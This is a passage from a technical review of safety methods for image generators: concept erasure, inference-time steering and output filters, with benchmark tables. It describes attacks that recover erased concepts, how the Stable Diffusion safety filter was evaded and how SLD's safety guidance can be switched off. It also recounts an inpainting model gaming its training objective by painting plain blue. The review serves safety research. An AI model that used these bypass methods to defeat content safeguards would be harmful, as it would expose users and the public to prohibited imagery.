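| Task vectors | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

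All seven methods work when tested with only the concept's name. The learned words brought the concept back in 71% of UCE's pictures and fewer than 1% of gradient ascent's, so gradient ascent seems to have destroyed much of the model's ability to generate the concept. It also destroyed a good deal else, as the last column shows. Gradient ascent and task vectors tended to replace the concept with one nearby substitute, while ESD's substitutes varied from picture to picture.

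This division has exceptions. Task vectors resisted learned words, yet the edited model filled a gap in Van Gogh's *Starry Night* with recognisable Van Gogh. Some of the tests are also weaker than they look. In the fourth column, the original model did the first ten of the fifty steps, so it produced part of each picture. When it did only five, STEREO's figure was 3% and UCE's was 43%. When the edited models filled gaps, the classifier detected the concept 62% to 69% of the time, but it was applied to the whole picture, including the part the researchers had supplied. The study also leaves out abstract concepts such as violence.

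In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested the inputs people use when they edit or personalise pictures. They erased ten everyday categories, such as airplanes and dogs, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD, UCE and Receler, a method trained against adversarial prompts. They then used an object detector to measure how often the category appeared. With ordinary prompts, the rate was 96% for the unmodified model, 26% for ESD, 18% for UCE and 15% for Receler. Adversarial prompts raised the rate to 67% for ESD and 37% for UCE but had no effect on Receler.

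Learned embeddings were more effective at undoing the erasure. People make these vectors from reference pictures and add them to a prompt to generate a particular subject, such as their own dog. Embeddings learned on the edited model brought the erased category back in 91% of ESD's pictures, 90% of UCE's and 56% of Receler's. Embeddings learned on the original model and then used on the edited one did so in 41%, 36% and 12%. The lower figures are more relevant to a company that keeps its edited weights private.

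The highest rates came from inverted latents. An inverted latent is the noisy grid from which a model would regenerate a given picture, and editing tools use it as a starting point. With no prompt, the erased category reappeared 93% to 95% of the time for all three methods. This is a serious problem for a service that edits uploaded pictures, but it is rather weak evidence that the model can still draw an airplane on its own. The researchers computed the grid from a picture of an airplane, and generating without a prompt mostly reverses that computation. Partway through generation, their remedy, IRECE, finds the region that corresponds to the concept and overwrites it with fresh noise. This lowered the rates to 35% for ESD, 42% for Receler and 54% for UCE.

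Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, instead looked inside the network with sparse autoencoders, which separate its internal activity into features much as Kumar and colleagues' replacement layer does with text. Using autoencoders trained on the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, they compared how the same features responded before and after erasure. They picked thirty features whose response to the concept had weakened and added a fixed signal to the edited model to restore that response, without changing the weights or the prompt. As a control, they added a signal built from random features.

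The audit tested six erasure methods on thirteen concepts, and 67 of the 78 combinations gave enough usable scenes. In 40 of those 67, the concept came back clearly more often than with the control. This happened in 26 of the 28 combinations involving objects or nudity, including all five for nudity, but in only 14 of the 39 involving artistic styles or copyrighted characters and logos.

The count of 40 is generous because it pools two ways of choosing where to intervene, which gave 22 and 37 separately. The researchers had also already looked at some of the test scenes, so they call the result exploratory. In a fresh test with everything fixed beforehand, on a model from which UCE had erased cats, a detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures and in none of the controls. That is below the 20-percentage-point margin they had required in the main audit. Three human raters accepted 10 of 20 sampled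 pictures from the same model, against 1 of 20 controls. A trial on FLUX.1-schnell showed little difference, with 11 of 48 against 8 of 48.

Recovering an erased concept is good evidence that the edit can be bypassed, but weaker evidence that the network could still produce the concept on its own. The added signal comes from the original model, and it can make the concept appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it. The edited network may therefore be generating a cat from what the researchers supplied, and Shi and colleagues leave open how much it had retained. The same doubt applies to embeddings learned from pictures.

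### Damage that the usual scores miss

Most erasure papers report small side effects, nearly always measured with FID and CLIP score. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed twelve safety methods and found both measures reported for ten of them and one measure for the other two. Neither measure checks whether a picture contains three vases when the prompt asks for three.

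They used TIFA, a test of about 4,000 harmless prompts, each with about six questions on the objects, colours, numbers and positions the picture should show. A vision-language model answers the questions from the picture, and the score is the percentage it gets right. They also used GenEval, a smaller test of whether the right objects appear in the right number and colour. The results below are for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The last column is the average share of unsafe pictures on four sets of adversarial prompts and on I2P's sexual prompts.

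| Method | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score | TIFA | GenEval | Unsafe pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 17.2 | 26.5 | 76.3 | 60.8 | 67.6 |
| RECE | 17.5 | 26.0 | 74.8 | 56.2 | 18.1 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 21.9 | 25.5 | 73.9 | 58.4 | 59.8 |
| DES | 16.2 | 25.5 | 71.6 | 56.7 | 1.0 |
| STEREO | 21.7 | 24.6 | 69.9 | 46.7 | 2.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 20.7 | 23.9 | 63.1 | 54.2 | 0.4 |
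| MACE | 24.9 | 23.8 | 62.6 | 36.2 | 7.4 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 32.3 | 22.4 | 60.7 | 39.5 | 35.1 |
| Safe-CLIP | 33.4 | 22.3 | 60.1 | 39.1 | 38.1 |

DES, which retrains the text encoder to move unsafe prompts away from their old vectors, shows how FID can be misleading. It ranks first of the eight methods by FID, with a better score than the model it started from, but third by TIFA, where it loses 13 points on questions about food. AdvUnlearn, which trains the text encoder against adversarial prompts, ranks third by FID and fifth by TIFA.

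CLIP score is more useful than the paper's title suggests, since it ranks the eight methods in almost exactly the same order as TIFA, with DES and Safe Latent Diffusion tied. But it doesn't show the full size of the loss. AdvUnlearn loses 10% of the original model's CLIP score but 17% of its TIFA score, and DES's CLIP score is about the same for food, which it draws poorly, as for subjects it draws well. The detailed tests also disagree with each other. STEREO does better than AdvUnlearn on TIFA but clearly worse on GenEval, so the choice between the two methods depends on which errors a developer most wants to avoid.

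Yousaf and colleagues trace much of the damage in methods that retrain the text encoder to crowding among its vectors. They take $B$ harmless prompts, scale each prompt's vector $z_i$ to length one, and compute the average squared distance from the mean vector $\bar z$:

$$S=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\|z_i-\bar z\|^2$$

If $S$ falls, the vectors for prompts such as "two golden retrievers" and "three golden retrievers" tend to move closer together, which gives the denoising network less information about how many dogs to draw. $S$ fell to 80% of its original value after DES and to about 72% after AdvUnlearn. Within DES, the subjects whose vectors converged most also had the largest drops in TIFA score.

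In support of this explanation, adding a penalty for crowding to DES's training raised TIFA from 71.6 to 74.5 and barely changed the share of unsafe pictures. The full version, SAGE, also preserves which prompts are close neighbours, and it reaches 75.4 on TIFA with 1.2% unsafe pictures. SAGE seems to avoid the trade-off here, though on Stable Diffusion 2.1 it still let through 12.2%. Crowding in the text encoder can't explain the losses of MACE and STEREO, which edit the denoising network.

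### Training against the attacks

The main response to the recovery results is to include the attacks in the training. *STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) does this in two stages. It first alternates between erasing the concept and searching for inputs that still produce it, keeping every input it finds. It then returns to the original model and erases the concept once, steering away from all the collected inputs and towards an "anchor" concept that protects ordinary pictures. It starts again from the original model because each round of attack and repair tends to weaken the model's other abilities.

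*A two-stage approach for making AI image generators safer*, from MBZUAI, the university where several of STEREO's researchers work, puts STEREO's average gain in robustness over other methods at 88.89%. *SuMa* (2025), which proposes a competing method, confirms that STEREO withstood a learned-embedding attack that defeated two other robust methods, AdvUnlearn and RACE.

Estimates of STEREO's robustness vary widely between papers. The automated attack P4D's reported success rate at eliciting nudity is 30% in Yin, Tian and colleagues' *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), 3.3% in Yousaf and colleagues' paper, and 0% in *VisualErase*. Yin and colleagues count any body part that NudeNet detects, whereas *VisualErase* counts only recognisable explicit nudity, which probably accounts for much of the gap.

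The damage to other concepts is less disputed. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that STEREO significantly harms concepts it should preserve. In *ActErase* (2026), STEREO completely removed all four listed objects, but other objects then appeared in only 39% to 60% of the pictures that should have shown them, compared with 65% to 73% for a gentler method. Both papers propose rivals to STEREO, but their results are consistent with the losses that Lu and colleagues measured.

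Yin and colleagues show why a robustness figure means little without a measure of damage. When they removed the part of their S-GRACE method that protects other concepts, the attack they tested never succeeded, but the CLIP score fell from 29 to 17 because the model could no longer generate coherent images.

Their results are also relevant to the battlefield policy. Averaged over ordinary prompts and automated attacks, S-GRACE let nudity through 9% of the time, violence 23% and illegal activity 51%. ESD let violence through 70% of the time. The researchers suggest that violence is harder to erase because its meaning is more complex. A fist, a fall and a burning house look very different, so there may be no single visual feature to remove.

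All of these methods still operate on text. *VisualErase* reports results from TINA+, an attack that starts from pictures and uses no prompt. Nudity reappeared in 47.5% of cases with STEREO, slightly more than with the unmodified model, and Taylor Swift's face reappeared in 94%.

VisualErase trains on pairs of pictures instead. One picture contains the concept, and the other is an edited copy without it, for instance the same person in the same room with clothes on. Let $z$ be the latent image of the original picture, $z'$ that of the edited copy, and $\alpha z+\sigma\epsilon$ the original after the program has added noise $\epsilon$, where $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ set the mixture. Ordinary training would teach the network to estimate $\epsilon$. VisualErase replaces that target with

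$$\epsilon'=\frac{(\alpha z+\sigma\epsilon)-\alpha z'}{\sigma},$$

which is the noise the network would have to subtract to arrive at the edited copy. Take one position in the grid with $\alpha=0.8$, $\sigma=0.6$, $z=1$, $z'=0.2$ and $\epsilon=0.5$. The noisy value is $1.1$. Subtracting the true noise leads back to $1$, the original, while the new target of about $1.57$ leads to $0.2$, the edited copy. The network learns this target both with the caption and with an empty prompt, and it also learns to treat the edited copies just as the original model would.

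Across seven attacks, including TINA+, the highest success rate was 0% for Van Gogh's style, 8% for Taylor Swift and 0.1% for nudity. Most of this resistance came from training with the empty prompt. When the researchers trained only with captions, TINA+ still recovered Van Gogh's style 66% of the time. The pairs also suit the battlefield policy better than a list of words does. A developer could pair paintings of wounded soldiers with copies that have only the wounds removed, so the training data shows what should stay. The paper doesn't try this, and covers only one style, one celebrity and nudity.

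These are the best robustness figures of any method here, but TINA+, the hardest test of VisualErase, comes largely from the same researchers. Some of the "clothed" pictures show a blur or a censor-like texture that the model has learned to paint. The evidence that VisualErase does little harm consists of an almost unchanged CLIP score and an FID that rose from 14.0 to 14.7 for Van Gogh and 15.5 for nudity, but fell to 13.8 for Taylor Swift. DES also improved on the original model's FID but lost accuracy on TIFA, so a TIFA result would be more informative.

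### Weights that anyone can download

Srivatsan and colleagues note that a filter for finished pictures works only if users never get the weights. Anyone who runs Stable Diffusion on their own computer can leave the filter out. They can also leave out IRECE, which runs alongside the model. An erased model has no separate part to switch off, which is the main argument for erasure in openly released models.

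However, a user with the weights can retrain them. Weng and colleagues cite earlier work that revived erased concepts by fine-tuning on a few samples. The seven attacks on VisualErase all leave the weights unchanged, so its near-perfect figures don't measure resistance to retraining. Probably none of these methods can prevent I2P-style misuse by someone with patience, some skill and example pictures.

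Erasure can still reduce a released model's unsafe output when nobody is attacking it. Yousaf and colleagues found that on I2P's sexual prompts, the unmodified model produced unsafe pictures 34% of the time, compared with about 1% with STEREO, AdvUnlearn or DES. On the violence prompts, the rate for Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 42% to 9% with AdvUnlearn and 3% with SAGE. Apps built on the edited weights would start from those lower rates even if their developers added no filter. Erasure helps most when the model's developer does it before the first release, since people can otherwise keep using the original weights.

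## Can an image be steered away from harm while it is being formed?

A diffusion model turns noise into a picture in about fifty steps, and a program can change the calculation at any of them. Steering methods do this without changing the weights, so a service could suppress open wounds for most customers and allow them for a publisher of first-aid manuals. A single model with the concept erased from its weights cannot do that. But anyone with the weights can turn the steering off, just as they can with an output filter.

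### Negative prompts

The simplest steering tool is the negative prompt, a second text that lists what the picture should not contain. It avoids the trouble that text encoders have with "no blood", because it contains just the word "blood" and the formula does the negating. Where classifier-free guidance uses the noise estimate without a prompt, $e(x)$, the program substitutes the estimate for the unwanted text, $e(x,n)$:

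$$e = e(x,n) + w\,[\,e(x,c) - e(x,n)\,]$$

Each step then moves the picture towards the prompt $c$ and away from $n$.

Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, found that negative prompts work with a delay. The ordinary prompt first renders the unwanted content, and the negative prompt then cancels it in the latent image. According to *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025), Ban, Wang and colleagues also found that a negative prompt can produce the thing it names when it pulls towards that thing more strongly than the ordinary prompt does.

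### Safe Latent Diffusion

A negative prompt alters the whole picture, including parts that have nothing to do with the unwanted content. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which Schramowski and colleagues introduced along with the I2P prompts, tries to change only the parts that are heading towards harm. The network makes a third noise estimate at each step, $e(x,s)$, where $s$ is a list of about twenty unwanted concepts such as "violence" and "blood". The program then subtracts a safety term $\gamma$ inside the guidance formula:

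$$e = e(x) + w\,[\,e(x,c) - e(x) - \gamma\,],\qquad \gamma=\mu\,[\,e(x,s)-e(x)\,]$$

The bracket in $\gamma$ is the direction in which the unwanted concepts would pull the picture. The factor $\mu$ decides how much of it to subtract, separately for every number in the latent grid:

$$\mu=\begin{cases}\min\big(1,\;k\,|e(x,c)-e(x,s)|\big) & \text{if } e(x,c)-e(x,s)<\lambda\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

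Here $k$ is the safety strength and $\lambda$ is the threshold that switches the correction on. (The published formula has "max" instead of "min", but the paper's text describes a cap at 1.)

Take a grid with only two numbers, and the paper's medium setting of $k=1000$ and $\lambda=0.01$. Suppose the estimates are $(0.2, 0.2)$ without a prompt, $(0.3, 0.3)$ with the user's prompt and $(0.4, 0.1)$ with the list of unwanted concepts. In the first position, the prompt's estimate minus the unsafe one is $-0.1$. That is below the threshold, so the correction switches on. The strength multiplies the gap to 100, the cap brings it down to $\mu=1$, and $\gamma=0.4-0.2=0.2$. In the second position the difference is $0.2$, above the threshold, so $\gamma=0$. With $w=7.5$, the combined estimates are

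$$0.2+7.5\,(0.1-0.2)=-0.55\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.2+7.5\times0.1=0.95.$$

Without the safety term, both values would be $0.95$, so SLD has reversed the first position and left the second unchanged. A negative prompt with the same estimates gives $-0.35$ and $1.60$. Like SLD, it pushes the first position away from harm, but it also shifts the second by $0.65$.

The threshold is only a rough test of whether the prompt moves the image towards harm, because it depends on the sign of the prompt estimate minus the estimate for the unwanted concepts. If the estimates for one position are $0.2$ without a prompt, $0.1$ with the prompt and $0$ for the unwanted concepts, the prompt moves the estimate towards harm. But the difference is $0.1 - 0 = 0.1$, so the correction stays off.

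Two more settings control the timing. During a warm-up period the program applies no correction, so that the picture's composition can form undisturbed. Momentum then strengthens corrections that keep pointing the same way. The program adds a multiple $m$ of a running average $\nu$ to the safety term, and updates the average after each step:

$$\gamma_t=\mu\,[\,e(x,s)-e(x)\,]+m\,\nu_t,\qquad \nu_{t+1}=\beta\,\nu_t+(1-\beta)\,\gamma_t$$

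The average starts at zero, and the medium setting uses $m=0.3$ and $\beta=0.4$. If the basic correction in the first position stays at $0.2$, the total rises to $0.236$ at the second step and levels off near $0.286$. The average also builds up during the warm-up, so after a ten-step warm-up the first correction applied is about 43% stronger than it would be without momentum. This helps remove large unwanted objects that formed during the warm-up.

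The table shows the percentage of I2P pictures that two automatic detectors flagged as inappropriate.

| Setting | Warm-up steps | Threshold | All prompts | Violence prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 | – | – | 39 | 43 |
| Negative prompt | – | – | 18 | 24 |
| SLD, weak | 15 | 0 | 29 | 36 |
| SLD, medium | 10 | 0.01 | 19 | 23 |
| SLD, strong | 7 | 0.025 | 13 | 17 |
| SLD, maximum | 0 | 1 | 9 | 14 |

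Medium SLD removes about as much harmful content as a negative prompt but changes the picture less. The maximum setting loses most of that advantage because nearly every position falls below its threshold of 1 and is therefore altered. Schramowski and colleagues note that its pictures often resemble those from a negative prompt. They also estimate that the detectors' false-alarm rate is about equal to the figures in the last row, so the true rate of harmful images at that setting may be close to zero.

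The strength setting suits the battlefield policy poorly because a weak setting usually removes superficial blood splatters, while removing severe injuries takes a stronger one. A service that allows depictions of war but prohibits open wounds would have to choose a strength that also removes much of what it allows. The service could shorten the list to "open wound, severed limb" in seconds, since $s$ is only text, but the paper reports results only for one general list.

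SLD also requires a model that has learned to represent harmful content, because it uses that representation to steer images away from harm. Schramowski and colleagues therefore advise against removing all inappropriate pictures from the training data. Their results suggest that SLD still works after moderate filtering. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, SLD at its maximum setting reduced the share of pictures flagged on the sexual prompts from 29% to 5%.

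Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* lists the medium values as the software library's defaults. It also says that setting the strength below 1 disables the safety guidance, so a user who downloads the model can remove the protection by changing one number.

### Filtering the prompt's vectors

SLD does badly against prompts designed to get past it. *SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) instead filters the prompt's vectors before they reach the denoising network, again without training. The developer supplies phrases for the unwanted concept, and the vectors of these phrases span an "unsafe subspace". To find the words responsible, the program leaves out each token in turn, averages the remaining vectors and measures how far this average lies from the subspace. If the distance grows, the missing token was pulling the prompt towards the subspace. SAFREE flags a token when the distance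 without it is more than 1% above the average distance for the other tokens.

SAFREE then removes the part of each flagged vector that lies in the unsafe subspace and keeps what remains within the space spanned by the prompt's words. The two-number word vectors from the cross-attention editing example show the effect. Let the unwanted concept "wound" be $(1,0)$ and the prompt consist of "bandage" at $(0.8,0.6)$ and "uniform" at $(0,1)$. The remaining vector is at distance 1 from the "wound" direction when "bandage" is left out and 0.6 when "uniform" is left out, so SAFREE flags "bandage" and reduces it to $(0,0.6)$. "Uniform" is unchanged, which is an improvement on the weight edit, but "bandage" still loses most of its meaning even though it is harmless.

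SAFREE's program uses the filtered prompt for only some of the denoising steps. The number of these steps is ten times $\mathrm{sigmoid}(1-\cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the original and filtered prompts, so it lies between five and nine. SAFREE also compares the latent features that the two prompts produce and scales down the low-frequency components, which carry the overall layout and colour, wherever the filtered prompt has made them stronger.

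Yoon and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with four sets of adversarial prompts designed to produce nudity. The table shows the percentage of those prompts that succeeded, along with the TIFA score, which measures how accurately the images match harmless prompts.

| Method | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiffAtk | TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 98.7 | 83.1 | 95.7 | 69.7 | 80.3 |
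| SLD, maximum | 74.2 | 57.0 | 83.7 | 47.9 | 72.0 |
| SAFREE | 38.4 | 11.4 | 58.5 | 28.2 | 79.0 |
| MACE | 14.6 | 7.6 | 18.3 | 17.6 | 71.1 |

SAFREE is safer and more accurate than maximum SLD and takes the same time, about 9.8 seconds per picture, compared with 6.8 for a model with edited weights. MACE resists the attacks better but does more harm to ordinary pictures. SAFREE also works on newer designs, though less consistently. On Stable Diffusion 3, it cut the success rate of P4D attacks from 72% to 27%, but that of Ring-A-Bell attacks only from 65% to 43%. Violence was harder to suppress than nudity. In the video generator CogVideoX-5B, SAFREE reduced the share of unsafe clips from 76% to 30% for sexual prompts and from 80% to 59% for violent ones.

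### Harms that pull in different directions

A real policy prohibits several kinds of content, which are usually put in one list. Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Collides* that this can badly weaken the protection. They ran SLD on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 500 sexual prompts. Without protection, the model produced harmful images for 67.2% of them. Steering away from "sexual" concepts reduced this to 3.2%, but steering away from all seven categories at once reduced it only to 48.8%. Steering away from "hate" alone raised it to 72.4%.

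Both effects follow if the categories point in different directions. Suppose sexual content lies in the direction $(1,0)$ and hate in the direction $(-0.6,0.8)$. A step away from hate is a step along $(0.6,-0.8)$, which leads towards sexual content. The average of the two directions is $(0.2,0.4)$, so a step away from both has only a fifth of the intended effect on sexual content. (SLD encodes the whole list as one text and doesn't literally average, but Xiang and colleagues measured a similar weakening.)

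The evidence for weakening is stronger than the evidence that steering away from one harm increases another. The rise from 67.2% to 72.4% is only 26 prompts out of 500. The rise shrank to 0.2 percentage points with a more detailed list of terms, and on Stable Diffusion 3 the rate fell slightly. The weakening appeared with all three lists tested, on both generators, and with both SAFREE and SLD. It was milder on Stable Diffusion 3, at 18.2% with the full list compared with 7.8% with the sexual terms alone.

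Their remedy, Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance (CASG), picks one category at each step. The network makes a noise estimate for every category $h_i$, and the program compares each category's pull with the prompt's own:

$$\cos\theta_i=\frac{g_i\cdot g_p}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_p\|},\qquad g_i=e(x,h_i)-e(x),\quad g_p=e(x,c)-e(x)$$

The program then applies SLD using only the category with the highest cosine similarity. This category can change from step to step as the picture develops. With SAFREE, the program picks the category whose subspace contains most of the prompt's vector. The table shows the percentage of harmful pictures on four benchmarks.

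| Method | I2P | T2VSafetyBench | Unsafe Diffusion | CoProV2 | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 42.2 | 58.3 | 52.3 | 28.2 | – |
| SAFREE | 20.0 | 41.5 | 24.2 | 14.2 | 3.9 |
| SAFREE with CASG | 18.9 | 37.5 | 17.5 | 11.8 | 4.0 |
| SLD, maximum | 12.7 | 25.2 | 15.7 | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| SLD with CASG | 10.2 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 3.9 | 10.3 |

CASG helps in every column and barely changes the CLIP score on harmless captions. The largest gain, on T2VSafetyBench, depends heavily on the wording of SLD's standard list. When Xiang and colleagues replaced its terms with synonyms, plain SLD improved from 25.2% to 14.8% and CASG's advantage shrank from 15.4 percentage points to 4.2. Each extra category also adds about one second per picture with SLD, because the network makes another estimate at every step.

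Xiang and colleagues also used the language model GPT-4o to choose a category from each prompt before generation. This came close to CASG on T2VSafetyBench, at 12.3%, but did worse than the full list on Unsafe Diffusion, at 20.1%. They attribute this to ambiguous prompts and to a choice that cannot change once generation starts. CASG, however, cannot leave a harmless image uncorrected, such as a battlefield without wounds, because some category always has the highest cosine similarity.

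### Predicting the finished picture

All these methods work with directions in a space of numbers, and none of them looks at the picture. Decoding the noisy latent image would mostly show noise, but there is a better way to look. As in VisualErase's training, the noisy latent image is a mixture $x=\alpha z+\sigma\epsilon$ of the clean image $z$ and the noise $\epsilon$. The network estimates the noise at every step anyway, so the program can solve for the clean image:

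$$\hat z=\frac{x-\sigma\,e}{\alpha}$$

The decoder turns $\hat z$ into pixels, which gives a preview of the finished picture. The preview is least accurate at the start, because any error in the noise estimate is multiplied by $\sigma/\alpha$ in $\hat z$. An error of 0.1 shifts $\hat z$ by 0.075 late in the process, when $\alpha=0.8$ and $\sigma=0.6$, but by almost 1 near the beginning, when $\alpha=0.1$ and $\sigma=0.995$. Early previews are also blurred, because a network trained on squared error predicts something like the average of all the pictures that could still emerge.

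A safety program can use the preview without describing it in words. In *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance*, Na, Kang and colleagues (2025) compute a safety score from the preview and use it to adjust the prompt's vectors during generation.

### Asking a VLM for the next negative prompt

*Dynamic VLM-Guided Negative Prompting for Diffusion Models* (Chang, Kim and Choi, 2025) describes VL-DNP, a method that pauses Stable Diffusion 1.4 at ten of its fifty steps and prompts Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open vision-language model (VLM), to name anything inappropriate in a preview of the predicted image. The answer becomes the negative prompt until the next check. The first check comes after about five steps, and half of the ten checks fall in the first quarter of the process. If the VLM outputs "buttocks", the following steps steer the image away from buttocks, and once they are gone, the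 VLM can drop the term and name something else.

The comparison below is with a fixed negative prompt. It shows the percentage of adversarial nudity prompts that succeeded and the CLIP score on 100 harmless captions.

| Method | Strength | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | – | 95.8 | 96.0 | 69.7 | 31.2 |
| Fixed negative prompt | 7.5 | 20.0 | 29.8 | 20.4 | 31.3 |
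| Fixed negative prompt | 15 | 0.0 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 29.6 |
| VL-DNP | 7.5 | 49.5 | 49.7 | 31.0 | 31.2 |
| VL-DNP | 15 | 8.4 | 22.5 | 9.9 | 31.1 |
| VL-DNP | 20 | 1.1 | 11.3 | 8.5 | 31.1 |

At equal strength, the fixed prompt blocks more attacks because it acts from the first step and doesn't depend on the VLM detecting anything. But VL-DNP can run at a much higher strength without spoiling harmless pictures. At strength 15, the fixed prompt let through 5.3% of the P4D prompts, while no VL-DNP setting got below 8.6%. This contradicts Chang and colleagues' claim that for every fixed setting, some VL-DNP setting does better. The fixed prompt can therefore be somewhat more secure, but VL-DNP produces better ordinary pictures.

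The FID results favour VL-DNP far more strongly, at 8 to 15 compared with 107 to 153 for fixed prompts. The paper lists no FID for the unmodified model, so the figures probably measure distance from that model's own pictures. If so, they mainly show that VL-DNP barely changes harmless pictures, which is what a service would want. However, 100 pictures are very few for FID.

Generating a picture took 29.7 seconds with VL-DNP, 12.0 with a fixed negative prompt and 8.0 with no protection. Each question to the VLM adds nearly two seconds, but it lets the developer apply a written rule while the picture is forming. The instructions to the VLM could allow smoke, horses and bodies but forbid open wounds. Chang and colleagues tested the method only on nudity. The VLM's answer also still has to be reduced to a few words that the text encoder can handle.

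### Repainting a region during generation

*GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) repairs the picture directly. At selected steps of generation, an "auditor" network classifies the current picture as safe, nudity or violence and marks the regions responsible. If it finds a problem, a separate inpainting model, which redraws part of an image to fit its surroundings, produces five alternatives for the marked region. The auditor scores each alternative for safety, visual quality and agreement with the prompt. The program accepts the best one only if it is safer than the original by a set margin and passes the other two tests. Otherwise, generation continues with the unchanged picture.

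In early training runs, the inpainting model learned to fill the marked region with plain blue, which satisfied the training objective but ruined the picture. A later version smudged hands and feet. The model learned to paint clothing over nudity only after the researchers added a steep penalty for large distortions.

The program also has to put the repair back into an unfinished latent image. For older diffusion models, it adjusts the empty prompt's vector until the generator's prediction matches the repair, then blends the repair in. For flow-matching models, it adds the amount of noise appropriate to the current step.

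GuardPaint reduced the success rates of all five attacks tested, but those rates were already low. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DACA's success rate fell from 8.25% to 1.94% and SneakyPrompt's from 7.00% to 1.79%. On FLUX.1-dev, SneakyPrompt's fell only from 8.25% to 6.99%. Dhoot and colleagues took the figures for the unprotected models from an existing benchmark instead of running those models themselves, so a difference of about one percentage point means little.

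For a harmless picture, the only added time is the auditor's quick check. A repair takes 7 to 8 seconds per audited step on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, and about 20 on FLUX.1-dev. With up to five corrections allowed, adversarial prompts took an average of 32 seconds per picture on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 136 on FLUX.1-dev, but these averages come from only ten prompts.

The auditor would probably also try to repaint parts of the battlefield painting that the policy allows, because its training labels classify blood and weapons in active use as violence.

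### How early a picture can be judged

VL-DNP starts checking after about a tenth of the process, while GuardPaint waits until about 70% of it is over, in large part because they check different images. VL-DNP decodes the predicted clean image, and GuardPaint decodes the current latent image with its noise still in it. Dhoot and colleagues say that coherent structure appears in the noisy image only after 70% to 80% of the steps. Their recommended setting audits only the last two steps, which makes GuardPaint close to an ordinary repair of a finished picture.

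Other researchers train detectors for unfinished pictures. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) classifies the predicted noise and stops the generation if that noise looks unsafe. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a small network to predict the finished picture's safety score from a partial one. Such detectors may not transfer between generators, because each generator has its own latent space. *FlowGuard* (2026) tries to overcome this with a simplified decoder and a filter that removes high-frequency noise.

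There is still little evidence that early judgements are reliable. Chang and colleagues say that their VLM could detect objects in blurred early previews, but they report no error rates by step. GuardPaint's auditor was right 88% of the time on its test pictures and missed 22% of those showing nudity. Another VLM supplied the labels used to score the auditor, and the researchers left out borderline cases, so accuracy on difficult pictures is probably lower.

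The answer also depends on what the policy prohibits. A diffusion model forms the broad layout first and the details later, so a naked figure that fills half the frame may be recognisable within the first quarter of the steps. An open wound on one soldier is harder to identify early, because in a preview it is only a small red patch that could just as well become a sash. A program that steers at that point may remove a harmless sash. If it waits until the wound is recognisable, too few steps remain for gentle steering to remove it, and the region has to be repainted.

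Despite these limits, VL-DNP and GuardPaint come closest to letting a plain diffusion model revise a draft. In VL-DNP, the preview serves as the draft, the VLM criticises it, and the remaining steps carry out the revision. But the generator receives only a few words to avoid or, in GuardPaint, a repainted patch, without the reason for the change, and the remaining steps still follow the user's original prompt. When Dhoot and colleagues tried a method of putting repairs back that used the adversarial prompt to work out the matching noise, it pulled the repaired region back towards the unsafe content.

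## How much of the safety of commercial image generators comes from filters around them?

A filter checks a generator's inputs and outputs without changing the generator. Companies that run image generators on their own servers rely heavily on filters, because their customers don't have the weights and so can't run the generator without the filters.

### The 2022 safety checker

Stable Diffusion came with a "safety checker" when its developers released it in August 2022. This small program inspects each finished picture and replaces it with a black one if it looks pornographic. It uses CLIP to turn the picture into a vector $v$, then compares $v$ with 17 stored vectors $c_i$, each of which represents an unwanted concept and has its own threshold $\theta_i$. The program blocks the picture if, for any of the 17,

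$$\cos(v,c_i) > \theta_i - a.$$

The adjustment $a$ is normally zero, but it becomes 0.01 if the picture resembles any of three more stored vectors, which represent young children. For example, a picture whose similarity to some concept is 0.195 normally passes if the threshold is 0.20. If the picture also seems to show a child, the threshold drops to 0.19 and the program blocks it.

The developers published the filter's 17 vectors but not the words behind them. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, recovered likely words by comparing the vectors with CLIP's vectors for a large vocabulary. All 17 concerned sex or nudity, so a battlefield painting showing open wounds would pass. They also got nudes past the filter by adding unrelated detail to the prompt. This worked because the filter represents the whole picture as one vector, and a nude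 on a billboard above a busy street contributes only part of it. People who ran the model on their own computers could disable the filter with one line of code.

### Filters that take a written policy

Adding a rule to the safety checker means finding another vector and tuning another threshold. Some newer filters take the rule in words. ShieldGemma 2, which Google released in 2025, is a VLM with 4 billion parameters that receives a picture and a written policy and answers whether the picture violates it. Google trained it on three policies, covering sexually explicit content, dangerous content, and violence and gore. The program reads off the scores $\ell_{\text{yes}}$ and $\ell_{\text{no}}$ that the model gives to "Yes" and "No" as its next word, and converts them to a probability:

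$$p=\frac{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}}+e^{\ell_{\text{no}}}}$$

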